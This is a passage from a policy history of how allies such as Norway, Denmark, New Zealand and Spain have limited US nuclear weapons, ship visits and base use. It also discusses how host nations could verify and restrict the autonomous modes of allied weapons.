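The Norwegian government insisted when it signed the 2021 agreement that its policies on foreign forces and nuclear weapons had not changed. It had made a similar argument in 2018 about American Marines training in Norway, saying they were there on rotation and not permanently. Moscow rejected that argument, according to Shephard Media's *Moscow slams Norway plans to double US troop presence*. Norway can defend its interpretation of the word "bases", but American troops who come and go all year through areas set aside for them can do much of what a permanent garrison does. A host that limits an ally's presence has to define "presence", and it can loosen that definition without announcing a new policy.

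The four Nordic allies on the European mainland now differ on nuclear weapons as follows.

| Country | Form of the limit | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Government policy | None on its soil in peacetime |
| Denmark | Government policy | None "under the present circumstances" |
| Sweden | Government policy | None on its soil in peacetime |
| Finland | Law, until 30 June 2026 | Allowed where its military defence requires them |

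Finland had the strictest limit and was the only one of these countries to abandon its own. Its Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 banned the import and possession of nuclear explosives even in war, and some Finns thought the ban would help only Russia if war came, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ. Parliament repealed the ban on 17 June 2026 by 125 votes to 61, Euronews (2026) reported, and the new law took effect on 1 July. The law made it legal to bring in nuclear weapons but did not itself bring any in. Finland's neighbours could keep their policies unchanged because these already allowed for an emergency.

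Denmark has made its peacetime condition harder to interpret. In 2025 the government drafted a bill to approve a defence agreement with the United States. The draft said that Danish policy ruled out stationing nuclear weapons in peacetime, but the government deleted this explanation because commenters disagreed about what it meant. The defence minister defended the deletion in a speech that May (Danish Ministry of Defence, *FM talepapir til FOU L 188 samråd B og C*, 2025). The minister asked whether Denmark was still in peacetime, answered only that the situation was historically serious, and said that the policy would stand until the government decided otherwise. The minister did promise to involve parliament in any change, which Hansen had not done.

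Norway, Denmark and Sweden have also joined talks on how French nuclear weapons could help to protect Europe. Kristersson and Frederiksen (2026) said in *Udtalelse af Sveriges statsminister Ulf Kristersson og Danmarks statsminister Mette Frederiksen* that the talks would not alter Swedish or Danish nuclear policy. Norway joined in May and said in *Norway and France sign mutual defence arrangement* (2026) that its own policy would not change. Denmark ruled out French nuclear weapons on its soil, according to Kyiv Post's *Finland to Lift Ban on Nukes as Europe Talks Collective Deterrence*. All three want the protection of nuclear weapons that other countries keep elsewhere, as Norway has since 1949. Lodgaard noted that a country that relies on the weapons but will not host them has less say in the policies of those that do.

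### Spain's refusal and Washington's answer

A host country can limit what an ally does from its territory without banning any weapon, as Spain did in 2026. American forces have used the Spanish bases at Rota and Morón since 1953. When the United States went to war with Iran, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez's government refused to let them take part from Spanish soil. The Americans moved more than a dozen refuelling aircraft out of the country within days, according to OPB's *A rift between Spain and Trump widens over Spanish opposition* (2026). The Aviationist (2026) reported that Sánchez told parliament Spain had rejected every flight plan connected with the war, including those for refuelling aircraft.

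Allies had restricted American military use of their territory and airspace before. France and Italy closed their airspace to the American aircraft that bombed Libya in 1986, and Turkey refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory in 2003 but allowed overflights. France opposed the Iraq war but let American and British fighters cross its airspace. Its foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, said there were "practices between allies that exist that we must respect". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the remark during the Spanish dispute.

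Washington's reaction was unusually hostile. On 3 March Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain (Hussein and Naishadham, *Trump threatens Spain with trade war after it refuses to roll over*, 2026). In April a US official told Reuters about an internal Pentagon email on ways to punish allies that had refused access. The options included suspending Spain from NATO and reviewing the US position on Britain's claim to the Falkland Islands (Euronews, 2026). The North Atlantic Treaty has no procedure for suspending a member. In Brussels in June, Hegseth sharply criticised the allies for denying the US access to bases (South China Morning Post, *Hegseth blasts Nato for not giving US access to European bases*, 2026).

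Yet by late August the United States was enlarging Morón to handle more B-52 bombers (Altman and Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain*). American planners evidently still valued the base, even though Spain had closed it to them during the war. Spain's refusal kept the country out of the operation and forced the Americans to reroute aircraft, but it did not stop the war. The measurable loss to the alliance was the use of two bases for one campaign, which was not a NATO operation.

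Spain could do this at less risk than some allies could. It is far from Russia and does not count on American troops arriving within days to defend it. A Baltic government that closed its airfields to an American operation would risk losing the forces that protect it.

### What a limit on autonomous weapons would contain

In a letter his office published in June 2026, Senator Gallego asked the Pentagon whether, and how often, it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. He also asked what safeguards protected civilians in host nations. His first question resembles the one Peterson put to Hansen in 1957, but it comes from an American legislator who wants the allies to know. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require the department to tell a host nation that such weapons have arrived.

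A host's first step would be to demand a written account of which weapons were on its territory, what targets they could attack without approval, and under what conditions. The account should go to several officials and a parliamentary committee, even if it stayed classified, because the Danish arrangement depended on a single piece of paper that a prime minister could keep to himself.

Deciding what to limit is harder with autonomous weapons than with aircraft. The 1951 line in northern Norway was easy to enforce because radar can show whether an aircraft has crossed the 24th meridian. A ban on autonomous weapons themselves would miss many of them, because autonomy may be only a software setting, and might also keep out air defences that a host wants. A better rule would limit how an ally may use a weapon. For example, Norway could require that in peacetime a person approve each target before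 an allied weapon on or above its territory attacks it. Allies would have to report any update that changed what a weapon could do on its own.

Norway's base policy suggests a way to check. Norwegian soldiers working alongside American crews at an agreed area would see which mode a battery was in, and Norway could ask to inspect the logs after each exercise. Neither method would rule out a hidden setting, but both would give Norway more evidence than Denmark had at Thule, where it relied on American assurances.

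The condition for lifting the limit would have to take effect much faster than the one in 1949. Norway's cabinet could expect days or weeks of warning before deciding to admit allied troops. A drone attack on an air base might leave minutes, so a rule that lapsed only after a cabinet meeting would leave the base undefended. Norway could decide in advance that interceptors guarding a staffed base may fire without approval once the government has raised the alert level, and keep the stricter rule for weapons that attack ground targets. It would have to say who may raise the alert and make sure an allied commander could not do so alone.

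Territorial limits would still matter for long-range weapons. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour could cover the 350 kilometres from the old exercise line to the Russian border in under two and a half hours. If it carried a list of target types and nobody could recall it, a navigation error could take it into Russia. Norway could set a boundary beyond which no allied weapon may search for targets on its own. The Pentagon's directive already limits such a weapon to the area its commander intended, and a host country could insist on a say in setting that area.

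The limit should also cover passage, as the 1968 notes on Greenland did. A host could let an ally ship autonomous weapons across its territory as long as they were unarmed or their autonomous mode was locked. The stored Marine equipment is a precedent for weapons that stay in the host country. Norway accepted aircraft support on the condition that the Americans chose the less worrying aircraft, and a host today could ask the Americans to store a version of a drone that always needs approval to attack. The Americans might refuse if that meant maintaining separate software for each country. Alternatively, they could store the standard version and keep the software for autonomous attacks outside the country, which would cause delays in a crisis.

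No rule about territory would cover every case. An American drone could take off from a ship in international waters and attack using Norwegian radar data, and Norway would need a separate rule for the data. The software that picks the targets might run on servers in another country. Spain's approach would cover some of these cases, since a host can refuse to support a particular operation whatever equipment it uses.

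A neighboring ally's policy could also undermine the limit. If Norway required approval for each target and Finland did not, the United States could keep its autonomous drones across the long border in Finnish Lapland. Norway would then have fewer drones to defend its northern coast and would still be within range of Russian retaliation if one made a mistake. The Nordic countries never agreed on a common nuclear policy, but nuclear weapons stayed in guarded storage, whereas drones launched from Lapland could be over Norway within minutes.

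## Nuclear ship visits: why Denmark stayed in and New Zealand was shut out

Norway and Denmark could refuse to host an ally's nuclear depot, but a visiting warship could bring nuclear weapons into harbour and leave with them a few days later. In the 1980s, Denmark and New Zealand both banned nuclear weapons from their ports and quarrelled with the United States over whether its ships were carrying them. The United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand, but Denmark held a snap election, settled on wording the United States could accept, and received an American destroyer a month later.

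### Why a navy stays silent

During the Cold War, American warships routinely carried nuclear depth charges, torpedoes and missiles into foreign ports, and the United States would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship had them. The policy was still in force in 2006, when a Navy instruction forbade personnel to reveal even "rumor, or speculation" about nuclear weapons on a specific ship, although the same public document said that the Navy generally did not deploy them on surface ships (Kristensen, *The Neither Confirm Nor Deny Policy*, 2006). Officials must give the standard reply even when the answer seems obvious, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Exceptions to the “No Comment” Rule on Nuclear Weapons*.

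The official reasons for the Navy's silence about nuclear weapons on its ships are that it strengthens deterrence and protects the ships against sabotage. For either purpose, the Navy also has to stay silent about ships that carry none. If it denied that one destroyer had nuclear weapons, its refusal to discuss the next would amount to an admission.

Hans Kristensen, a researcher who has long opposed the policy, argues in *In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant* that these reasons were secondary and the main aim was to get American ships into foreign ports whatever the host's nuclear policy. A State Department telegram of April 1988 gives this some support. In it, the department told every American diplomatic post that the United States gave no assurance, "explicitly or implicitly", that it complied with a host's ban.

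A government with such a ban could accept American silence about a ship's weapons, knowing that some ships probably broke its rules, or it could try to find out. Asking the captain would cause trouble, but so would announcing that it admitted only ships it had judged to be free of nuclear weapons, because that would publicly identify every ship it let in as carrying none. In its 1988 press guidance, the State Department objected to any procedure that created "the assumption" that a visiting ship had no nuclear weapons. By that reasoning, Denmark's ban was already a problem, and it could coexist with the American policy of silence only while nobody officially connected the two.

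Denmark once told the United States that its ban on nuclear weapons covered visiting ships. Kristensen (2006) reconstructs the episode from declassified cables in *USS Randolph and the Nuclear Diplomatic Incident*. When the aircraft carrier Randolph visited Copenhagen in July 1966, the American embassy told reporters that the ship had no weapons aboard that would violate Danish policy on "stationing" them. The embassy chose that word because the State Department did not count weapons on a visiting ship as stationed. In April 1967, a Danish naval officer handed over clearances for five more visits and said that the ban covered ships in Danish waters. The American ambassador recommended complying. The State Department refused because some of the ships carried nuclear weapons, and authorised the ambassador to suggest cancelling that year's visits instead.

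According to a Danish Foreign Ministry document, the ambassador went further and asked Prime Minister Jens Otto Krag whether to end American naval visits. Krag agreed to go on accepting the silence, and the government decided to stop reminding the Americans of its ban. Nearly twenty years later, the Danish ambassador to New Zealand explained the arrangement diplomatically, saying Denmark did not ask because it did not want "an expression of distrust to hang in the air between allies".

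### New Zealand and the Buchanan

David Lange's Labour Party won New Zealand's July 1984 election on a promise to make the country nuclear-free. New Zealand belonged to ANZUS, a 1951 defence pact with Australia and the United States. Washington cancelled its planned ship visits to avoid provoking Lange, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific*. The United States then asked to send the Buchanan, an ageing destroyer whose anti-submarine rockets could carry conventional or nuclear warheads.

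New Zealand suggested a ship that could not carry nuclear weapons. The Americans declined because they did not want to appear to give in to a policy that could spread to allies such as Japan, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *New Zealand makes waves for US Navy*. They thought it was unclear enough whether the Buchanan carried nuclear weapons that its visit would cause little fuss. Lange recalled that "near-uncertainty was not now enough for us", since people would see the ship's arrival as a surrender whatever it carried. The government refused the visit on 4 February 1985, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*.

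Under the law New Zealand's parliament passed in 1987, the prime minister may admit a foreign warship only if "satisfied" that it will not be carrying a nuclear explosive device. The foreign ministry's *Diplomatic Clearances for Aircraft and Vessels* explains that officials first assess what the vessel is capable of carrying, and the crew does not have to declare anything. Many accounts, including Cronic's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*, say that New Zealand required ships to declare whether they were armed, which Kristensen rightly calls a widespread misperception. Even without a declaration, the prime minister's decision reveals what New Zealand has concluded, so the Americans objected to it almost as much as they would have to a direct question.

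Secretary of State George Shultz set out the response in a memo to President Reagan on 21 February, now in the Reagan Library's *ANZUS* files. He doubted that the measures alone would change New Zealand's position. One purpose was to discourage similar port bans "in other, more critical areas". He ruled out economic sanctions, partly because they could upset Australia and let Lange cast the United States as the villain. Reagan then cancelled joint exercises, postponed military visits, left exchange posts empty as officers finished their tours, and deferred arms sales. The United States also shared less intelligence with New Zealand.

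In December 1985, a US Defence Department official said that the United States could do without New Zealand's four frigates and its ports, but wanted "to remind allies that a treaty is a treaty", according to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive.

Shultz met Lange in Manila in June 1986 but failed to change his position. In August, after talks with Australia in San Francisco, the United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand "pending adequate corrective measures", as Papers Past's *U.S. suspends treaty tie* reported. Australia said it disagreed completely with New Zealand's policy, but it kept its own defence ties with both countries. New Zealand's parliament passed the ban into law in June 1987. Washington had already carried out its heaviest threat, so it had little left to deter the vote.

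Lange called the loss of the alliance a "price we are prepared to pay". NZHistory's *New Zealand becomes nuclear free* adds that in 1989, 52 per cent of New Zealanders preferred breaking defence ties to admitting nuclear-armed ships.

New Zealand's relations with the United States took about thirty years to mend. New Zealand sent troops to Afghanistan after 2001, and in 2012 the US defence secretary eased restrictions on New Zealand ships visiting American bases. The National Bureau of Asian Research (2014) judged relations almost normal once HMNZS Canterbury had docked at the American naval base in Hawaii. In 2016 Prime Minister John Key approved a visit by the destroyer Sampson, the first American warship to call since the 1980s. In July 2025 New Zealand joined Talisman Sabre, a large exercise led by the United States and Australia, according to Chatham House's *New Zealand should rethink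 its pivot towards the US* (2025).

This became possible because the United States took tactical nuclear weapons off its ships in 1991 and 1992. A New Zealand prime minister could then be satisfied that a visiting destroyer carried no nuclear weapons without confirmation from an American official. New Zealand did not amend its ban, and the US Navy still refused to confirm or deny whether its ships carried nuclear weapons.

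### Denmark's reminder

On 14 April 1988, Denmark's opposition majority imposed its last anti-nuclear resolution on Poul Schlüter's government. It noted that Denmark had refused nuclear weapons on its territory, including its ports, for thirty years, and required the government to notify visiting warships of that policy. Schlüter had offered to notify only governments. Sauerberg (1988), in *The General Election in Denmark 1988*, points out that the resolution did not follow the New Zealand model, and that the difference between the two Danish proposals seemed too small to cause an election.

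Schlüter called an election anyway, five days after the resolution. Sauerberg counts the resolution as the government's 23rd formal defeat on defence and suggests that Schlüter was tired of governing this way. A quick election also gave small parties no time to collect the signatures they needed. NATO was a good campaign issue, since 59 per cent of Danes supported membership that March and 16 per cent opposed it.

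The allies' alarm was real, but the Danish government helped arrange how they expressed it. At Denmark's request, Shultz issued a statement saying that the United States was "deeply distressed". Kristensen shows in *The 1988 National Election* that Shultz was careful to warn of serious consequences only if Denmark implemented the resolution in a way inconsistent with the American policy of not saying whether its ships carried nuclear weapons. Unnamed NATO sources told a Danish newspaper that the alliance could live with the text as long as captains did not have to reply. A State Department spokesman dropped the condition the same day and described the resolution itself as the conflict.

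Allies then increased the pressure on Denmark. The West German foreign minister sent a letter of concern, NATO moved a Nuclear Planning Group meeting from the Danish town of Kolding to Brussels, and Britain and France postponed ship visits. The American ambassador reported to Shultz that these steps had kept NATO on the front pages. When asked about the election, a White House spokesman replied that "Danish" was breakfast to him, and an official apology followed that night.

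Officials at NATO headquarters told the Los Angeles Times that the measure would make the plan to reinforce Denmark in a crisis useless. British and American forces would come with ships whose weapons neither government would discuss, and the Danish ban would still apply because war would not yet have begun.

Petersen calculates that in the 10 May election the NATO issue moved a few per cent of voters from the opposition to the government's side, although the gains went to the right-wing Progress Party. The parties behind the resolution still had 89 seats to the government's 86. They lost their majority only on 3 June, when the Radicals joined Schlüter's new coalition.

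On 7 June the foreign minister sent every embassy in Copenhagen a note restating Denmark's peacetime ban on nuclear weapons, including in its ports. This fulfilled Schlüter's April offer to notify governments. The minister added that Denmark's procedure respected its allies' policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of such weapons. From then on, each port clearance would state that the government "assumes" the visit would comply with Danish rules, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In its reply, the United States welcomed the statement about the allies' policy but did not mention the ban. In July the Conyngham, a destroyer certified to carry nuclear weapons, called at Aalborg.

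### Was it the ambiguity?

| | New Zealand | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | The prime minister must be satisfied that each ship has no nuclear weapons, in peace or war. Nuclear-powered ships are also banned | Visitors must know about a peacetime ban. Nuclear-powered ships may enter |
| Strategic position | Remote, with ports the US Navy did not need | At the exit from the Baltic, which about 500 Soviet warships a year used |
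| Alliance | Three members, so Washington could deal with Australia separately | Sixteen members, with joint plans to reinforce Denmark |
| American fear of imitation | Strong, especially over Japan and Australia | Strong, since other NATO members also had bans |
| Room for ambiguity | Almost none, because each decision was a public judgement | Plenty, because nobody had to judge any ship |

Denmark and New Zealand differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot by itself isolate the effect of ambiguity. Denmark's own history provides better evidence, because its location and allies were the same in 1967 and 1988. In 1967 it attached a condition to visits, and the United States raised the possibility of ending them. The ships came back when Denmark withdrew the condition. The 1988 crisis ended once Denmark had put in writing that it respected its allies' policy of neither confirming nor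 denying that their ships carried nuclear weapons.

Denmark banned nuclear weapons but did not ask whether visiting American warships carried them, and Washington accepted this. New Zealand could probably have had the same arrangement, but Lange refused an American ship because he could not be sure it was free of nuclear weapons. In 1986 Lange and his deputy, Geoffrey Palmer, complained that Washington had accommodated Denmark's ban but not theirs. The American embassy replied that its warships had made 13 port visits to Denmark in 1985, totalling 62 ship days, according to The Press' *U.S. affirms Danish stand* (1986). Those visits included a battleship fitted with a cruise missile that came in a nuclear version.

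The State Department thought the ban did not cover weapons on visiting ships, while Danish ministers told voters it did. A Danish official at NATO admitted to the Los Angeles Times in 1988 that allied ships had sometimes brought nuclear weapons into port, "but we closed one eye".

Denmark's location limited what Washington could do, because ending the American guarantee of its defence would have weakened West Germany and the barrier to the Soviet Baltic fleet. Since NATO cannot suspend a member, Denmark would probably have stayed in even with a New Zealand-style law, though with fewer allied visits and less reliable plans for reinforcement. Ambiguity over whether visiting ships carried nuclear weapons better explains why the quarrel ended so quickly and did Denmark so little harm.

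Kristensen thinks that punishing New Zealand failed as a warning, since Denmark had its crisis three years later and Sweden's governing party decided in 1990 to enforce its own ban. That judgment seems too harsh, because Sweden was not an ally and the Danish opposition asked for much less than New Zealand had. No other American ally adopted a law like New Zealand's, though it is hard to know how many would have done so without the punishment.

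### What each country got

New Zealand lost a defence guarantee, years of joint training and part of its access to American intelligence. Nobody attacked it, so the loss of the guarantee was never tested. In return it got a legal safeguard that every government since 1987 has kept. The law lowered the chance of a nuclear accident in New Zealand's harbours, or of an attack on an armed ship there, but it did not affect how the United States controlled the weapons at sea.

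Denmark lost a NATO meeting and a few port calls, yet ships capable of carrying nuclear weapons kept arriving under a procedure that could not detect a violation. The problem ended when President George H. W. Bush removed the weapons from ships. Kristensen believes that disputes over port visits, including those in Denmark and New Zealand, helped persuade some of Bush's officials that the weapons were no longer worth the trouble. He cites no document for this, and the end of the Cold War gave Bush a stronger reason to remove them.

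The question of nuclear ship visits may return, because the United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for ships or submarines. In *Neither Confirm Nor Deny*, Larsen and Wirtz (2025) ask whether the Navy should change what it says about nuclear weapons as a result. In *Full Steam Ahead on the SLCM-N*, Trachtenberg (2026), a former Pentagon official, rejects the arguments against putting the missile on surface ships. If the missile is deployed on them, New Zealand's prime minister will again have to judge ships that may be nuclear-armed. Australia has chosen the Danish approach. Its government says it understands and respects the American silence, even as it prepares to host more nuclear-capable bombers, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Performing fealty in a nuclear alliance*.

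### A destroyer with an automatic mode

Suppose an American destroyer visits the Danish port of Aarhus. Its air defences can shoot down incoming missiles and drones without an officer approving each shot. Suppose also that Denmark requires this approval in its ports in peacetime, because a rescue helicopter or airliner could be overhead.

New Zealand's test would not work for autonomous weapons. Officials in Wellington can often clear a ship by establishing that its type cannot carry nuclear weapons. Most large modern warships have some automatic defence against missiles, so a test of capability would keep out nearly all of them, probably including some of Denmark's own. The Danish rule would have to cover how the crew uses the system.

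That would be much harder for outsiders to establish than the presence of a nuclear weapon. Kristensen could infer that the Randolph had probably carried nuclear depth charges in 1966 because crew books from other years listed a special division of 24 to 30 men who handled them and a Marine detachment guarded them. An automatic mode leaves no such traces, and a software update can change what it does without altering anything a visitor would see.

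A visiting navy could still offer its host several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A written declaration of the modes on board and who may switch them | What the visitor has promised, and which officer is responsible | Whether the crew keeps the promise |
| A lock on the firing circuit, sealed in front of a Danish officer | That the weapon cannot fire until someone breaks the seal | Other weapons on the ship |
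| A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the installed software | That the software is the declared version and nobody has updated it | How that version behaves |
| Tamper-resistant logs, handed over after the visit | Which mode the system was in, and who or what ordered any shot | Anything in time to prevent a mistake |

Changing any part of the program changes its fingerprint, so Danish engineers could compare the fingerprint with the declared one without reading the software. They would learn much more by testing the system against simulated helicopters and drones, but those tests would also reveal its weaknesses, so the US Navy would almost certainly refuse.

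The Navy would have reasons to resist even the milder checks. An attacker who learned that ships in Aarhus had to wait for approval might choose to strike there. Denials would also be a problem again, because if the Americans told Denmark that the automatic mode was off, their silence in another port would suggest it was on.

However, the Navy has less to hide with automatic defences than it had with nuclear weapons. It would not say whether a warhead was on board, but everyone knows that warships have automatic defences. The Navy keeps secret how well they work and how to fool them. A confidential statement of which mode they are in would reveal little of that, and a sealed lock would reveal almost nothing, so the lock is the check the Navy is most likely to accept in a quiet port. It would need a quick way to break the seal under attack, and the log would record who broke it.

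Disclosure after an accident might be easier to negotiate. The Pentagon normally refuses to say whether a nuclear weapon is present, but after a nuclear accident inside the United States, its personnel must confirm a weapon's presence in the interest of public safety. Allies could agree that if a visiting ship fires at something by mistake, the host receives the logs within a day. The visitor would not have to disclose anything unless such an accident happened, though the agreement would not prevent the first mistake.

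Software updates need a separate rule, which could be modeled on New Zealand's clearances for foreign military aircraft. MFAT's *Military Aircraft Annual Clearance Maritime Surveillance and Visit by French Navy Vessel* (2025) describes how the prime minister can approve whole categories of these aircraft for a year at a time. Denmark could clear a class of ship for a year based on its declared software, and require a new declaration after any update that changed how the system chose or engaged targets. The Pentagon already has to identify such changes in weapons that need senior review, but the many defensive systems exempt from that review would need a separate definition of which changes count.

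The easiest course would be to reuse the 1988 wording and assume that each visiting ship complies with Danish rules. But if a visiting destroyer then shot down a helicopter over Aarhus, the Danish minister would have no record of which mode the ship was in and no right to ask for one.

A country that demands more of visiting navies would be safer if its neighbors made the same demand. New Zealand was the only one of three allies to do so, and the United States could isolate it without losing a port it needed. If the Nordic and Baltic governments asked every visiting navy for the same declaration, including one another's, the United States could not easily single out one of them. It could also give them all the same answer, so nobody could infer anything about its ships in one port from its silence in another.

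## Shared control and consultation over nuclear weapons

New Zealand and Denmark tried to keep an ally's nuclear weapons out of their ports. Other allies allowed the weapons in but wanted a say in their use. The United States gave a few of these allies the physical means to prevent a launch and promised to consult the rest if there was time. Large cuts in nuclear weapons came only after 1979, when NATO governments accepted new American missiles along with an offer to negotiate their removal.

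### Two governments, two keys

In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, NATO agreed to take American intermediate-range missiles and to store American warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. Under the dual-key arrangement, the ally operated the missile or aircraft and the United States kept the warhead. Either side could block an attack, the American president by withholding the warhead and the ally's government by ordering its crews not to fire. The Thor missiles in Britain had physical keys, one for a British officer who started the launch and one for an American officer who armed the warhead.

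American crews operated many other weapons in Europe by themselves, and there the host had much less.

| Weapon | Who operated it | Who held the warhead | What the host could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor missiles in Britain, until 1963 | British crews | United States | Refuse to turn its key |
| Jupiter missiles in Italy, until 1963 | Italian crews | United States | Refuse to turn its key |
| American bombers in Britain | American crews | United States | Rely on a promise of a joint decision |
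| Cruise missiles in Britain, from 1983 | American crews | United States | Rely on the same promise, or obstruct the missiles' move off base |

West Germany and Italy at first accepted American weapons without asking when or how they might be used, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. Italy later wanted the right to authorise the use of every nuclear weapon on its soil, not only the Jupiters. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, Michaels's history of how NATO planned to decide on nuclear use, describes how American officials first offered a vague sentence about following NATO procedures. The Italians were not satisfied, and the United States gave way. In a cable held by the National Security Archive, the American embassy in Rome suggested that early agreement could make the Italians easier to deal with on costs.

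In 1983, British ministers considered demanding a dual key for the cruise missiles but decided against it. They thought the demand would imply that Britain had lost confidence in the Americans, and they expected Italy to make the same demand. They also noted that West Germany's domestic politics ruled out even an indirect share in controlling a weapon that could reach Soviet territory.

Britain still had some physical leverage, because American crews were supposed to drive the cruise missiles to firing areas outside their bases and needed the cooperation of the British authorities to do so. A US Senate report called this "an effective potential veto", but it was unreliable. The crews could technically fire from inside the base, and if a nuclear attack looked imminent, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, always an American general, could send the missiles out without asking.

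### Coded locks

American control of dual-key weapons depended on a few guards. Some warheads were already attached to allied missiles and aircraft so that crews could launch quickly. An American memo in the National Security Archive warned that allied forces could "easily help themselves" to these weapons without American consent, and that Washington had no effective plan to stop them. In a study published by the Archive, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy called the arrangement "fictional" custody. According to the Archive, the committee's staff were especially worried about Turkey, where they thought the leaders of an army coup "might seize control" of poorly protected weapons.

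President Kennedy responded in *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) by ordering locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to use it. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out the options a week earlier. The best available device was an electromechanical lock that kept a bomb or warhead from working until someone entered a preset number. Some older bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner had no solution yet for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for a few soldiers to fire near the front.

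Wiesner expected the locks to stop a deranged individual and to deter troops, American or allied, from firing without orders in a crisis or battle. They could not fully protect a weapon seized by an organised group or a foreign power, because thieves with enough time might bypass the lock. Full protection would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tampered with them.

The protection also depended on who kept the number. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it, down to the American officer guarding the weapon, in which case the weapon would be as ready to fire as it had been without a lock. This made the locks easier to accept for generals who feared delay. Officials also changed the name from "Prescribed Action Links" to "Permissive Action Links", which sounded less restrictive. But because any level of command could hold the number, a later president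 could weaken the safeguard without removing any locks.

American nuclear bombs in Europe still have coded locks, but cautious allies deserve little credit for them. Congress and the White House wanted the locks partly because they did not trust allied forces, and the locks strengthened the American veto without strengthening any other country's. Host countries did benefit, because the locks made it less likely that a rogue crew or a thief would set off a bomb on their territory.

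Holding a key to the weapons also gave a host country no say in whether they stayed. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy ordered the American crews in Turkey not to fire their Jupiter missiles without his personal authorisation, even if attacked, according to the History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out*. He then secretly agreed with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to remove the Jupiters from Turkey. Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes how Washington then had to persuade Turkey and Italy to give up their Jupiters. Turkey's defence minister warned that removing the missiles would hurt confidence in the United States.

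### A promise to consult if there was time

For weapons without a second key, allies depended on American promises. In late 1950 President Truman told reporters that the United States had always actively considered using nuclear weapons in Korea. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days. Truman assured Attlee that he would not use the bomb without consulting Britain unless the United States was under attack, but refused to put this in writing. The National Security Archive's *Consultation is Presidential Business* (2005) traces what followed. In 1952 the two governments announced that using British bases in an emergency would be a joint decision "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". Later prime ministers asked each new president to renew the understanding, and as far as the records show they always succeeded.

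Washington kept the details of its understanding with Britain secret so that other allies would not ask for the same. In 1965 the understanding was extended to cover American nuclear depth charges stored in Britain for the Dutch navy. This gave Britain a say over weapons meant for Dutch aircraft, under an understanding the Dutch did not know about.

By May 1962 the United States had about 5,000 nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. The European allies wanted some control over them and a guarantee that Washington would not withdraw them unilaterally, according to The Press' *Nuclear Arms* (1962). They feared both being dragged into a nuclear war and being left without nuclear protection, and American officials hoped that one set of guidelines would calm both fears.

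The guidelines that ministers approved in Athens that month made the promise depend on the kind of attack. If the Soviet Union launched an unmistakable nuclear attack, the allies accepted that chances to consult would be "extremely limited". If it launched a large conventional attack, they expected to consult. If it made a smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold, any decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" in the North Atlantic Council. The United States and Britain also promised to consult about using nuclear weapons anywhere else in the world, "if time permits".

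The promise to consult was therefore firmest where governments had the most time. It did not specify who would decide after they had consulted. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, thought the Council would decide after the president had released the weapons to him. West Germany's top officer believed the Council had to be unanimous. Norstad's successor, Lyman Lemnitzer, was asked during a 1966 exercise what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons, and he replied that he put them on the Secretary General's desk.

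### The Nuclear Planning Group and the views of host states

Several people proposed sharing the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 1963 the American strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that five members should decide by majority in wartime. Three countries without nuclear weapons could then have outvoted the United States and Britain on the use of American and British weapons, which neither would have accepted. American officials offered a jointly owned nuclear force, but nobody could work out how it would fire without American consent, and the allies had dropped the idea by the mid-1960s.

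The allies settled for information and a voice in planning. Sayle (2020) argues in *A nuclear education* that American officials gradually traced many of NATO's tensions to how little the allies knew about the American arsenal and its intended uses. In May 1965 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed a special committee of defence ministers to study the problem, and its work led to the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. The group first met in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967. NATO's *50th Anniversary of the First Meeting of the NPG* (2017) lists ministers from Canada, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Britain and the United States.

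The group worked on peacetime policy and had no substantive part in wartime decisions. A Dutch or Italian minister could now question American plans and help write guidelines, such as those of 1969 on the first use of nuclear weapons in a war, but could not vote on whether to fire the weapons.

West Germany wanted more say because NATO would probably have used many of the weapons on German soil. In April 1967 it asked for a "special influence" for host countries. A year later the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected. These were the countries on or from whose territory the weapons would be used, the countries that supplied the warheads, and the countries that supplied or crewed the aircraft, missiles or guns.

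This stopped well short of a veto. When Norway asked in 1960 for a guarantee that nobody would use nuclear weapons against targets on its territory without its approval, Norstad promised prior approval only "to the maximum practicable extent". A Kennedy-era document, described in the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020), listed foreign governments that Washington had to consult and also covered deployments in countries where it saw no need to consult.

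Some allies were unsure how much influence they wanted. In the mid-1950s Danish officials worried that voters would press the government to refuse if they learned Denmark could affect a nuclear decision. West German officials wanted to be heard, but they saw some advantage in leaving the decision to Washington. They feared that a slow decision would let a war move deeper into Germany, where later nuclear strikes would do more damage.

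### Why the procedure stayed vague

In the summer of 1968 NATO's staff sent member governments a questionnaire asking who would make the final decision, who could start consultations, and how the nuclear powers would learn their allies' views. Every ally except the United States answered, and they largely agreed. They wanted to discuss requests in the Council or its defence committee and have the Secretary General pass the results to the nuclear powers, which would still make the final decision.

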